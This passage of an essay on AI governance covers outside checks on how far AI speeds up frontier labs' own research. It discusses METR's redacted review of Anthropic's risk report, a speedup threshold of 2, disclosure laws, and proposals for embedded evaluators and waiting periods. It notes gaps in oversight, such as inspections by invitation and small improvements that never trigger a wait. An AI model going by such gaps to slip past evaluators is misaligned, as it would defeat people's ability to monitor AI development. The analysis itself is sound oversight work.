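The public still has to take much of it on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The agreement did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it.

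The arrangement also showed how a company's public and private accounts can differ. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

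The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the increase. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether a company is above or below 2. Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

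METR's position resembled that of nuclear inspectors at a declared site. It could measure what Anthropic showed it, but had no right to arrive uninvited or look for things the company had not mentioned. An inspection by invitation can badly mislead, as the American tour of Dimona did in 1967, though eleven weeks with internal data are much harder to stage than a tour. A company that wanted to hide an acceleration would more likely invite no one.

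### What the law lets outsiders check

Current laws cover some matters related to automated research but not its speed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. This is useful because it applies to models the public cannot use. But the requirement, as quoted by Chan and colleagues, is to describe an approach, and a company can do that fully without revealing whether it has doubled its pace of research.

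The California act also protects certain employees who warn the authorities of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. An employee who knew only that research was going much faster might not be able to show such a danger. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which would help outsiders separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better software. The disclosure would not show how much compute went to research agents.

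Stock-market rules led Anthropic to disclose, in the filing for its sale of shares, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This statement deserves more weight than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors. But the rules exist to protect investors, and a private company, or one that treats the details of its research as trade secrets, can leave out most of what an outside observer would want to know.

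OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for mandatory safety rules in September that year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain that a company reporting alone may help its competitors and attract regulators' attention. A shared requirement would remove that obstacle to disclosure. They recommend common standards for measuring automation inside the companies, and expect outsiders' inferences from indirect signals to be "far less reliable."

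In his November essay, Amodei goes further and proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Permanent evaluators would not need an invitation. They could follow the same measurements from month to month, see how a company divided its chips, and test a model before its release. The waiting period would give them time to test the model before it sped up any research. But someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and if that depended on a benchmark score, the decision would be as uncertain as Anthropic's threshold of 2. A company could also make many small improvements that never triggered the wait.

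Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. An evaluator with access to the company's job records could check whether it keeps to this, but outsiders without that access could not.
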